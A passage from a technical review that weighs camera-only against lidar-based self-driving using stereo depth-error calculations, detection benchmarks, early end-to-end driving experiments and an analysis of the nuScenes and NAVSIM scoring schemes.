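Finally, a network can learn cues that nobody writes down as a formula, such as texture, shadows and the usual layout of streets. It often learns them from lidar. *CAM3DNet* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how BEVDepth, an influential camera-only detector, improved by using lidar distances as training targets. A model that drives using only cameras can therefore have learned to judge distance partly from lidar.

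### How the error grows with distance

Two cameras side by side allow a calculation that needs no assumption about the road or the object. Suppose they face forward, a distance B apart. A point Z metres ahead and X metres to the right of the left camera appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the left image and f(X − B)/Z pixels from the centre of the right one. The difference is the disparity:

d = fB / Z, so Z = fB / d

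Differentiating Z with respect to d gives −fB/d², which equals −Z²/(fB). A small disparity error Δd therefore causes a distance error of about

ΔZ ≈ Z² Δd / (fB)

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length (f) of 1,000 pixels, a baseline (B) of 0.2 metres and a disparity error of a quarter of a pixel. At 50 metres, the disparity is four pixels and the distance error is about 3.1 metres. At 100 metres, the disparity is two pixels and the error is 12.5 metres, four times as large at twice the distance.

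Measuring disparity to within a quarter of a pixel is demanding. Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) report in *TruckDrive*, a dataset from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, that they keep their cameras aligned to within 0.015 degrees. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a rotation of 0.015 degrees between two cameras shifts the disparity by 0.26 pixels.

Automotive lidars typically err by a few centimetres at either distance. The long-range lidars on Torc's truck reach 400 metres, where the disparity between the two cameras in the example would be half a pixel, enough for only a very rough estimate of distance. Torc's lidars also measure how fast each point is moving towards or away from the truck, which most lidars cannot do.

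In town, the camera error hardly matters for braking. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 19 metres, and at that range the two-camera error is under half a metre. At 120 km/h, the same car needs 86 metres. If it waits until the obstacle seems to be 86 metres away, and the quarter-pixel error makes everything look too far, the obstacle is really 78 metres away and the car hits it at about 40 km/h. A sensible planner would brake earlier, but this safety margin reduces speed or comfort, and too large a margin makes the car brake for things that are not in the way. The problem is worse for fully loaded trucks, whose stopping distance at 120 km/h Ghilotti and colleagues put at more than 150 to 200 metres.

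Closing speed is even harder to estimate if the car calculates it by subtracting one distance estimate from another. For two estimates made half a second apart, starting at 50 metres, the calculated speed could be wrong by about 11 metres per second if the distance errors are in opposite directions.

### Why learned models depart from the formula

A network that uses several cues over many frames has more information than two matched pixels provide. When it uses an object's known height, the same algebra applies with H in place of B. For a 1.7-metre pedestrian at 100 metres, a quarter-pixel error then changes the distance estimate by about 1.5 metres instead of 12.5. The assumed height becomes the weak point, since overestimating it by 10% puts the pedestrian 10% too far away.

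Averaging over frames also helps. If the errors were independent, averaging 16 frames would cut the typical error to a quarter of its size. But a misaligned camera produces the same error in every frame, which averaging doesn't reduce.

Ghilotti and colleagues measured errors that differ greatly from the formula's predictions. They trained several distance-estimating networks on lidar data from their truck. Among the networks using two cameras, set 1.57 metres apart, the most accurate at short range had an average error of 2.5 metres for distances up to 50 metres and 20.2 metres for distances of 150 to 250 metres. The error rose about eightfold, whereas the square law predicts a rise of about 64-fold between the midpoints of those ranges. But the short-range error is far larger than a quarter-pixel slip would produce with cameras that far apart. The network was probably matching some points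 wrongly, which the formula does not cover.

A network with a single camera did almost as well up to 50 metres, with an error of 2.7 metres, but fell behind at longer distances, where its error was 28.4 metres. Results on ordinary car datasets are in a similar range. *LiAuto-GeoX* (2026), a multi-camera model, has an average error of 10% to 14% of the distance on four of these datasets.

Learned speed estimates are much more accurate than the subtraction above suggests. Pang and colleagues' camera-only detector, which uses information from earlier frames, has an average speed error of 0.28 metres per second on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded city drives. The benchmark calculates this error only for objects that the detector finds and locates accurately, many of which are parked.

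### The gap in detecting objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same nuScenes scenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Adding up their categories gives these shares:

| Distance | Camera found it | Lidar found it | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
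| 0–10 m | 81% | 84% | 5% |
| 10–30 m | 58% | 69% | 20% |
| 30–50 m | 38% | 57% | 35% |
| Over 50 m | 23% | 38% | 58% |

The camera and lidar detectors perform almost equally well close to the car, but lidar's lead grows to 19 points at 30 to 50 metres. Lidar did much better on trucks, while the camera did slightly better on traffic cones, which are small enough to fall between laser beams. Of the pedestrians, 14% were detected only by the camera detector and 21% only by the lidar detector, so dropping either sensor would mean missing some of them.

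An object counts as "found" only if its predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 30%, seen from above. A pedestrian's box 60 centimetres across fails that test if it is more than about 32 centimetres out of place. Many of the camera's misses are probably pedestrians who were detected but placed slightly out of position, an error that may not matter much for braking at 40 metres. Both detectors date from 2022–23, and when Cao and colleagues tried camera detectors of different strengths, the stronger ones found more.

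Progress on this benchmark has been modest since then. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Pang and colleagues' 2026 detector reaches 57.1, two points above the camera detector and eight below the lidar detector that Cao and colleagues used. On Argoverse 2, where labels extend to 150 metres, it scores 26.6.

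The sharpest contrast between cameras and lidar comes from Ghilotti and colleagues' motorway truck data. Within 50 metres, the camera detector scored 35.5 and the lidar detector 30.1. From 50 to 150 metres, the camera detector scored 11.1 and the lidar detector 22.3. From 150 to 250 metres, the camera detector fell to 0.3, while the lidar detector stayed at 22.3. Combining the two sensors barely improved on lidar alone at long range.

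The cameras' limits explain only part of that collapse. A network that only drew 2D boxes on the images still scored 43.2 at 150 to 250 metres, so the objects were visible, but the 3D detector could not locate them in 3D. The detector also used lower-resolution images because full-resolution ones needed too much computing power. Better networks and faster computers could recover some of the loss.

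Radar may offer a cheaper remedy. Beuck and colleagues cite a camera-and-radar detector that beat a lidar-only one on cars 30 to 100 metres away. However, it was trained using lidar distances and scored only 7.0 at 60 to 100 metres. *FOMO-3D* (2026) found that a lidar system also benefited from added camera detections, most of all with rare and distant objects.

### People drive with their eyes

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, often argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car can drive with cameras and a neural network. Musk repeated the point in July 2026, according to IT之家's *沃尔沃放弃激光雷达，马斯克称早就警告过他们* (2026).

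People drive using the light that reaches the windscreen, so that light must carry enough information to drive about as well as a person. This does not show that a particular camera captures the information or that a particular network can extract it.

Good eyesight resolves details about a sixtieth of a degree across. The camera in the worked example has about 17 pixels per degree, so it would miss detail that a driver could see. The cameras on Torc's truck average 73 pixels per degree, which is better than the eye, but the threefold reduction leaves the network with about 24. However, a driver gets tired and sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, while a Tesla's eight outside cameras cover every direction at once.

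The largest difference is probably in the brain. Eyes are only about 6.5 centimetres apart, a third of the spacing in the example, and many countries allow people with sight in only one eye to drive. Drivers must therefore judge longer distances mostly from size, motion and knowledge of the world. Learners have spent years watching people and objects move before their first driving lesson, whereas a driving network has to get the same knowledge from its training data.

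Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov accepts that people can drive using only their eyes. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* (2026), he calls cameras reasonable for an assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers, but argues that weak sensing makes the safety curve "[flatten] out way too early" for a car that should be far safer than a person.

Many human crashes come from distraction, alcohol or fatigue, so a camera-only car could beat the average driver without seeing any better. The disagreement is about how much more safety can be gained after those causes are removed, and how much of that gain depends on better sensing. Dolgov's example of a pedestrian whom lidar detected in a dust storm shows that some of it does, but one example is not enough to show how much.

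### What lidar costs now

In 2019 Musk called lidar "expensive and unnecessary", according to Carscoops. The word "expensive" is now hard to justify. Hesai, which has 43% of the Chinese market for cars' main lidars, earned 978 million yuan from its lidar business in the third quarter of 2026, according to *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成* (刘, 2026). It shipped about 729,700 units, so it earned an average of roughly 1,340 yuan, or $200, per unit. Shipments rose 65% in a year while the company's total revenue rose 34%, so the average price has probably fallen by a fifth or more.

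That average mixes lidars for cars with lidars for robots, and a robotaxi's long-range units may cost far more. A carmaker must also pay for mounting, wiring, cleaning and extra computing. Nebot and Berrio Perez's estimate that Waymo's hardware costs ten times Tesla's covers a whole vehicle with many sensors, so a $200 lidar does not refute it. But for an ordinary car with one lidar, the sensor's price is no longer a strong argument against using it.

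Cheap lidar also weakens an older explanation of the two camps. In *To Lidar or Not To Lidar*, written before Tesla's driverless rides, Koopman argued that sensor cost forced companies to choose between a huge fleet of customers' cars with cheap sensors, as Tesla did, and a small fleet with excellent ones, as its rivals did. Tesla's cars produced too much data to label by hand, which pushed the company towards end-to-end learning. Hesai now ships more than 600,000 driver-assistance lidars a quarter, so a carmaker can have both a large fleet and lidar.

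### Who is adding lidar and who is dropping it

Most of the recent decisions favour lidar. 禾赛科技's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) lists new orders for Hesai's high-end lidar from Cadillac, Geely, Great Wall and an unnamed leading European carmaker. Wuling has chosen a cheaper lidar for its mass-market cars, and Leapmotor is adding blind-spot lidars. Hesai's managers expect demand to grow as carmakers move towards Level 3, where the driver may look away, and 刘 reports that the company's Level 3 project with Mercedes-Benz is on schedule. Hesai is a supplier describing its customers' motives, but its account is plausible because a carmaker takes on more risk once the driver stops watching.

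In *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*, Castillo (2026) says Rivian's planned lidar version of the R2 will not reach customers until 2027. Castillo, who owns two Rivians, thinks cameras have improved enough for the company to drop the plan.

Volvo is ending lidar features on its EX90 and ES90 in several markets and will stop collecting data from the lidars in cars already on the road. In Norway, it is paying owners €1,800 for features that will never arrive. Musk responded that he had tried to warn Volvo, but IT之家 traces the decision to the bankruptcy of Volvo's lidar supplier, Luminar. That would give Volvo a reason to drop lidar whether or not cameras are enough.

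## What have small vehicles and early road tests shown?

Researchers first let a neural network steer a real vehicle in the late 1980s. Since then, experiments on toy trucks and slow-moving cars have shown that a network can learn to follow a road from camera images, and does so far more reliably if its training includes examples of getting back on course. There is much less evidence on whether lidar would help, although a group in Estonia has tested cameras and lidar on the same road.

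### ALVINN, DAVE and PilotNet

ALVINN steered Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University had equipped with computers, a camera and a laser range finder. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 1,217 inputs: a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, an 8-by-32 grid of distances, and one number for whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. The network had about 37,000 connections, roughly a thousandth of DrivoR's parameter count.

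Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 simulated road images because real recordings with enough variety would have been hard to collect. At the network's low image resolution, simulated roads looked much like real ones. ALVINN then drove the van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program drove the same course at twice the speed on a faster computer, but Carnegie Mellon's engineers had spent many months developing that approach, while ALVINN's training took half an hour.

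Pomerleau already recognised that a network also needs examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake. At forks, the network's output could swing back and forth between the two roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training methods that later let ALVINN learn from a human driver in under five minutes, on roads ranging from unpaved single lanes to marked multi-lane ones.

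DAVE was an off-road robot with two cameras, mounted 11 centimetres apart, and no range finder. LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* how they built it from a radio-controlled truck half a metre long. They note that cameras are cheaper and less bulky than lasers or radar, and harder for others to detect. The project ran from September 2003 to June 2004. According to NYU, its success contributed to the US government's decision to launch a larger programme on learning robots.

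A person wearing video goggles drove the truck around parks, gardens and building sites, always going straight until an obstacle came close. The network learned from 95,000 pairs of images, or just under two hours of driving. About 5% of the frames had radio interference, which the researchers left in so that training would resemble real use.

The network's choice of left, right or straight differed from the human driver's in 35.8% of frames on recordings it had not seen. LeCun and colleagues point out that this overstates the problem, since a robot can often pass an obstacle on either side. From a plot of 8,000 recorded frames, they concluded that the robot would have avoided nearly all the obstacles. Yet *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) put DAVE's average distance between crashes at about 20 metres in complex surroundings, or ten seconds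 of driving at its usual two metres per second. The surroundings may have been harder than those in the recordings, but the contrast is an early example of how differently a policy can perform in open-loop and closed-loop tests.

Bojarski's team at NVIDIA, which included two of DAVE's developers, moved the method to a full-size Lincoln. Their network, later known as PilotNet, had 250,000 parameters and turned images from one front camera into steering commands. It learned from about 72 hours of driving on motorways, local roads and unpaved tracks, by day and night and in rain, fog and snow. The team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane.

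To teach the model to recover from drifting, the team mounted two extra cameras to the left and right during data collection. An image from the left camera shows roughly what the centre camera would see if the car had drifted left, so they paired it with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. They also warped the images to simulate other shifts and rotations, treating the road as perfectly flat. This distorts cars and poles but apparently did little harm.

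The team first tested PilotNet in a simulator that warped recorded video in the same way. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. They assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, so for n interventions in T seconds,

autonomy = (1 − 6n / T) × 100%

Ten interventions in ten minutes therefore give 90%. On the road, the team measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel, New Jersey, to Atlantic Highlands. If each takeover lasted six seconds, that would mean 12 an hour. If each lasted three seconds, the same 12 would give 99%, so the percentage depends partly on how quickly the driver hands control back. The car also drove ten miles on a multi-lane motorway without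 a takeover.

### Following directions on a toy truck

PilotNet's test drives left out junctions, where a network also needs to know the route. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues gave their network a route command in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), as DrivoR's developers later did. In their best design, the command selects which output branch to use. Each instruction has its own branch, and all the branches share the same image-processing layers.

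"End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning" reports tests on a one-fifth-scale truck whose steering and speed were controlled by a model using a single webcam. The model was trained on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area. The test route had 14 intersections, and a person told the truck which way to go at each one. A helper stepped in if the truck hit something, left the road for more than five seconds or missed the same turn twice.

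| Version | Missed turns | Interventions per run | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 0.67 | 2:19 |
| Command as an ordinary input | 11.1% | 2.33 | 4:13 |
| No recovery recordings | 24.4% | 8.67 | 4:39 |
| No image variation | 73% | 39 | 10:41 |

Codevilla and colleagues had found that side cameras like NVIDIA's did not make the policy robust enough, so they made the recovery recordings by adding gradual errors to the driver's steering. The truck drifted, the driver corrected it, and the network learned only the correction. This was exhausting for the driver. In a parallel experiment in the CARLA simulator, such recordings made up only about 12 minutes of the two hours of training data, but they raised the share of completed trips from 56% to 88% in the training town and from 22% to 64% in a new one.

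The image variation included random changes to brightness, contrast and blur, as well as blocked-out patches. Without it, the simulated car still completed 80% of trips in the town where it was trained, but none in the new town. The real truck also did badly without it, possibly because it was trained mostly in sunshine and tested under cloud. The researchers ran that version only once, to avoid breaking the truck.

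The simulator results also show that distance between infractions can be a misleading measure. In the training town, a network that received no commands drove 5.76 km per infraction, compared with 2.34 km for the best commanded network. The network without commands could take the easiest road at every junction, and it reached its destination on only 20% of trips.

### Learning from takeovers

All these vehicles learned from examples of correct steering. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) instead used reinforcement learning on a real car. Their company, Wayve, fitted a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, with one camera. The policy controlled both steering and speed, and its reward depended on how far it drove before the safety driver took over. The driver then put the car back in the lane while the onboard computer updated the network.

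The route was 250 metres of private road, and an attempt ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h. The policy that worked directly from pixels needed 35 attempts, or 37 minutes, before a test drive had only one takeover. A version that first compressed each image into a short code needed 11 attempts, or 15 minutes, and its test drive had no takeovers. Driving straight ahead at constant speed led to 11 takeovers, so the road required steering. These were the best results for each version, and the researchers had already tuned the learning settings in a simulator.

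The experiment showed that a car can learn to stay in its lane from takeovers alone. However, the car was tested on the road where it was trained, and the whole route takes about a minute and a half at 10 km/h. Kendall and colleagues also note one difficulty in scaling up: a better policy causes fewer takeovers, so it has less to learn from. Wayve soon turned to learning from human examples and, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), reached complex urban streets a year later with conditional imitation learning, the method used for the toy truck.

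### MIT's small network and its simulator

In 2020 researchers at MIT and partner institutions tried to make the control part of a driving network small enough to inspect. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* describes a controller of 19 artificial neurons that receives 32 features from the image. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the researchers trained it on many hours of driving video from the Boston area, then tested it on a real car, where they could examine which parts of the image influenced the steering. The figure of 19 is a little misleading because it leaves out a separate perception module that interprets the image first. If that module misses the edge of the road, the controller can't recover that information.

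VISTA, another MIT project, addressed the shortage of recovery data with a simulator built from recorded drives (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, 2020). When the simulated car moves off the recorded path, VISTA takes the nearest real image, estimates the distance of each pixel, and redraws the scene from the car's new position. It can do this for shifts of up to 1.5 metres and rotations of up to 15 degrees. The policy was trained without data on how the human had steered. It received a reward for every step it stayed within a metre of the human's path, and training continued until it had driven 10 km without leaving its lane.

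The team then put the policy in a Toyota Prius, which drove at a constant 20 km/h while the network steered. The test used more than 3 km of rural roads absent from the training data. These roads had no clear lanes or edges, and vegetation grew through the cracks. When the car started from near-crash positions, the VISTA policy recovered about twice as often as a policy trained with the PilotNet method, which uses imitation with extra side views. The two policies differed in both training images and learning method, so either could explain the gain.

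Policies trained only in CARLA, whose streets are computer-drawn, did not work on the real car at all. ALVINN had learned entirely from artificial images three decades earlier, but its 30-by-32-pixel images contained few details that could distinguish them from real ones. A modern network can learn to depend on simulated textures that real roads don't have. VISTA reduces this problem by starting from photographs.

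### Cameras against lidar on a rally road

The University of Tartu's road test comes closest of these to a matched comparison, in which only the sensors differ. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2023) used a lidar that produces images with three channels: distance, the strength of the returning laser light, and background infrared light. Colour photographs also have three channels, so the same network could process either. The researchers shrank the camera images to match the lidar images, at 264 by 68 pixels, which made the comparison fairer but removed much of the camera's advantage in detail.

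Researchers trained a slightly modified PilotNet on 460 km of human driving, mostly on narrow gravel roads from Rally Estonia, and repeated the training three times for each sensor. Each trained model then steered a Lexus in both directions along a 4.3 km stretch that was not in its training data, at 80% of a human driver's speed. A safety driver intervened whenever the car seemed to be in danger.

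Two technical problems spoiled half of the tests. In November 2021, a software error swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images, so the researchers discarded those results and tested the cameras again the following May. By then the lidar was in a different position on the car, which badly affected the driving policies that used lidar. The valid daylight tests therefore took place half a year apart, and Tampuu and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. An earlier preprint (Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues, 2022) also lists the faulty runs.

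| Distance per intervention | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, correct input | 1,199–4,232 m | 2,811–4,233 m |
| Daylight, faulty input | 665–744 m (colours swapped) | 252–481 m (sensor moved) |
| Night | Left the road at once (colours swapped) | 1,027–2,792 m |
| Snow | Left the road at once (colours swapped) | 226–425 m |

The daylight tests with correct input give little reason to prefer either cameras or lidar for this task. The camera policies needed 13 interventions in about 25 km and the lidar policies seven. If the two sensors were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The three camera policies, though trained in the same way, needed two, four and seven interventions, and one lidar policy needed two on one day and none on the next.

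The night and snow results favour lidar more clearly. Swapped colours probably don't explain the camera policies' failure, because policies with the same fault still drove more than 600 metres between interventions in daylight. A lidar provides its own light, so its images change less after dark. The training data contained no driving at night or in snow, so the test shows that lidar policies coped better with conditions they had not trained for. It doesn't show how well a camera policy could drive at night after training on night-time recordings. Being able to manage without such recordings matters more to a university with 15 hours of data than to a company that can collect them from millions of cars.

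Tampuu and colleagues also trained policies on one lidar channel at a time. The policy given only the strength of the returning light, which forms an image much like a black-and-white photograph, drove 4,223 metres per intervention. The policy given only distances managed 76 metres before the researchers cut the test short. So the lidar policies' success cannot have come from distance measurements alone, and those measurements may have contributed little. Pomerleau had similarly found that replacing ALVINN's range finder readings with a constant, obstacle-free image made no noticeable difference to its driving.

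A gravel road and the low grass beside it are at nearly the same distance from the car but differ in brightness, so it makes sense that distance adds little to road following. Both Pomerleau and the Tartu group expected distance to matter more when a car must avoid obstacles or other vehicles. Neither experiment therefore did much to test lidar's main advantage.

*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained separate policies for a camera, a lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole images. All three types steered a full-size car. Each sensor had its own type of image- or point-processing network, so this is not a matched comparison. The event camera also revealed a new case of causal confusion. Its signal depends on how the car is turning, so a policy trained by imitation could infer the current steering from the signal and ignore the road.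 Such policies appeared to work on recordings but failed when they drove. The team fixed this by making the simulated car steer at random before each training example, so that its motion no longer indicated the correct steering.

### The limits of slow and short tests

None of these experiments tested anything like the pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Apart from the toy truck and the Twizy, the networks controlled only the steering, so they could not have braked. Several tests also excluded encounters with other traffic from the results. Tartu's safety driver took over for every oncoming car, and Tartu did not count these takeovers as interventions. Wayve discarded attempts that other drivers had interrupted.

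Speed makes the gap wider. A vehicle travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. The following figures assume half a second to react and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Example | Reacting | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 km/h | ALVINN's van | 0.25 m | 0.02 m | 0.27 m |
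| 10 km/h | Wayve's Twizy, at its limit | 1.4 m | 0.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 20 km/h | MIT's Prius | 2.8 m | 1.9 m | 4.7 m |
| 120 km/h | A car on a motorway | 16.7 m | 69.4 m | 86.1 m |

Slow tests can also make judging distance look like a solved problem for a vision-only car. A two-camera system's error grows with the square of the distance, so its error at the point where the car must start braking grows with up to the fourth power of speed. With the two cameras from the earlier example, the quarter-pixel error amounts to about four millimetres at the Twizy's stopping distance and about nine metres at the motorway car's.

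Short tests also miss rare faults. PilotNet drove ten motorway miles without a takeover, which is encouraging, but a policy that needed one every 3.3 miles on average would still have a 5% chance of doing the same. NVIDIA's simulated test routes covered 100 miles in about three hours. Americans drive 100 million miles per road death, a distance that would take more than 340 years of non-stop driving at that pace. A few hours on the road can expose a frequent fault, such as the toy truck's inability to recover without the right training, but cannot show that severe crashes are rare.

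Road tests are also expensive, so researchers would like to predict their results from recordings. Tampuu and colleagues checked how well this works on 17 sets of test drives. Policies with larger steering errors on recordings tended to drive shorter distances between interventions, with a correlation of −0.76. Jerky steering on recordings had a similar correlation, at −0.72. Steering error still leaves about 40% of the variation in distance unexplained. The 17 sets also included the runs with swapped colours and a moved lidar, whose poor results probably make the relationship look stronger than it would be among policies that all work properly.

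## Do vision-only models match multi-sensor models on recorded drives?

On NAVSIM, the main benchmark built from recorded drives, the best vision-only models score higher than the lidar models in the comparisons below. Adding lidar to a network while changing little else raises the score by at most about two points out of 100. Both results are encouraging for cameras, but they are weak evidence of how much lidar helps, because the benchmark contains little of the driving in which accurate distances matter most. An older test on the nuScenes city drives was even less informative, because a network could match the leading models without using any camera or lidar data.

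### Path error on nuScenes

Researchers used to compare planners on nuScenes by path error, the average distance between the planned position and the human driver's position after one, two and three seconds. VAD, a camera-based planner, had errors of 17, 34 and 60 centimetres, an average of 37 centimetres.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera images or lidar. Its average path error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used sensors. But a human had driven that past path, so it may have revealed what the driver was about to do. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested a network, Ego-MLP, that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading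 and a route command. It still did as well as VAD and UniAD, two leading camera-based planners.

| Planner | Path error | Hits an obstacle | Crosses the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no images | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, without the car's own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
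| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

In 73.9% of the nuScenes data the car is driving straight ahead, so its position over the next three seconds depends mostly on its current speed. VAD had learned to rely on speed, another case of causal confusion, and this helped it score well on the benchmark. When Li and colleagues blanked out every image, VAD's detector found nothing, but its path error rose by only nine centimetres. When they halved the speed reading and left the images alone, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

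The last column of the table shows how often each model crosses the edge of the road, which path error does not capture. Ego-MLP does so nearly twice as often as UniAD because it has no information about where the road goes. Optimising for one measure can also make a planner worse on another. UniAD has an optional final step that moves its planned path away from other road users. In one version of the model, this step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%, because it does not account for the road edge.

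Some researchers still report path error. Wozniak and colleagues give 0.57 metres for PRIX, the lowest of the seven camera-based models they compare, but well above the blind network's 0.35 metres. This result is a good reason to ignore path error, and it isn't evidence that PRIX drives worse than the blind network.

### How NAVSIM scores a path

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark designed to fix these problems. It draws on 120 hours of driving recorded with eight cameras and five lidars, so it can test both vision-only and multi-sensor models. The team removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction, which lowered that strategy's score from 79 to 22.

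The model receives the sensor data from one moment, with up to 1.5 seconds of history, and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves a simulated car along the path while everyone else moves exactly as in the recording. Because the model never sees the result of its actions, this is still an open-loop test, but the program checks for collisions instead of measuring the distance from the human's path. It combines five sub-scores, each between 0 and 1:

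PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) compares the distance the car covers with the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to hitting someone, and C (comfort) is 0 if it accelerates or brakes too sharply. Benchmark tables show the results multiplied by 100.

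Suppose the pedestrian steps out from behind the van, and the rule-based planner could safely cover 20 metres in the four seconds. A model that slows smoothly and covers 16 metres has an EP of 0.8:

| What happens | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slows smoothly, keeps its distance | 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 | 91.7 |
| Stays clear, but brakes too sharply | 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 0) / 12 | 75.0 |
| Misses the pedestrian narrowly | 1 × 1 × (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 50.0 |
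| Hits the pedestrian | 0 × 1 × (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 | 0.0 |

The benchmark score is the average over about 12,000 such scenes. If a model collides in one scene in 100 and otherwise averages 91.7, its score is 90.8. A one-point difference can therefore mean one more collision per 100 scenes, or just slightly slower driving.

The human drivers' score of 94.8 needs particular care. Dauner and colleagues discarded every scene in which the human path scored below 80, and a collision, a departure from the road or a near miss always brings the score below 80. The human drivers therefore have perfect safety marks by construction. They lose points almost entirely because they cover, on average, only 87.5% of the distance the rule-based planner could:

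(5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.948

A model can offset some collisions by driving further than the humans did, so 94.8 is not an upper limit on scores or a measure of how safely people drive.

Dauner and colleagues compared PDMS with closed-loop results for 151 planners and found that PDMS predicted those results better than distance from the human path did. However, the planners received exact object positions, so the experiment does not show how well PDMS predicts the closed-loop driving of models that use cameras. The team also warns that a high PDMS does not always mean good closed-loop driving, because small errors cannot build up when PDMS is measured. This version of the benchmark also ignores traffic lights and does not penalize the car for most collisions in which it is hit from behind.

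### The scores so far

All scores below are from the first version of NAVSIM, on its standard test scenes, called navtest. ResNet-34 is a small image network from 2015. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and Qwen3-VL-2B is a vision-language model with about two billion parameters.

| Model | Sensors | Image encoder | Training signal | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | Cameras, lidar | ResNet-34 | Human paths, scene labels | 84.0 |
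| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | ResNet-34 | Human paths, scene labels | 88.1 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | Cameras, lidar | ResNet-34 | Human paths, then reinforcement learning | 91.2 |
| DriveUniWAM | One camera, lidar | DINOv3-L | Human drives, then NAVSIM's score | 91.5 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | ResNet-34 | Human paths, scene labels | 83.8 |
| PRIX | Cameras | ResNet-34 | Human paths, scene labels | 87.8 |
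| iPad | Cameras | ResNet-34 | Human paths, scored candidates | 91.7 |
| DR-VLA | Cameras | Qwen3-VL-2B | Human paths, NAVSIM's sub-scores | 92.1 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | DINOv2 | Human paths, NAVSIM's sub-scores | 93.7 |
| RAP-DINO | Cameras | DINOv3-H+ | Human paths, redrawn scenes, scored candidates | 93.8 |
| Human drivers | | | | 94.8 |

In *DR-VLA*, Tian, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a model for four-legged delivery robots and trained a separate version for NAVSIM. That version proposes 64 paths and picks one with a scorer trained on NAVSIM's sub-scores. It scores 92.1, or 89.5 without the part that predicts how the scene will develop.

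The four best models in the table use only cameras, so a model can reach a high PDMS without lidar. This doesn't show that lidar is useless, because the models differ in many other ways. RAP-DINO, the largest model that Feng and colleagues trained with their redrawn scenes, has about 888 million parameters, while three of the four lidar models use the small ResNet-34. A fair test would compare RAP-DINO with and without lidar.

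Training on the benchmark's own score also helps. The practice began in 2024 with NAVSIM's first competition, whose winner extended TransFuser with a network that predicts the sub-scores of candidate paths. DiffusionDriveV2 has the same sensors and encoder as DiffusionDrive but adds reinforcement learning, and it scores 3.1 points higher. A higher progress score than the human drivers' is one sign of such training, because a model is unlikely to learn to exceed their progress by copying them. RAP-DINO scores 90.3 on progress, compared with the humans' 87.5.

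That extra progress offsets some of RAP-DINO's mistakes in the score. With the same progress and perfect safety it would score 96.0, but it loses about 1% of its marks for collisions, 1% for leaving the road and 3% for near misses. The marks lost for collisions are equivalent to roughly 110 full collisions in 13.5 hours of simulated driving, or one every seven minutes. The scenes are unusually difficult and the other drivers don't react, so this is not a crash rate for ordinary driving. Still, scoring within one point of the human drivers does not mean that the model drives nearly as safely as they do.

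### EMMA and its successors

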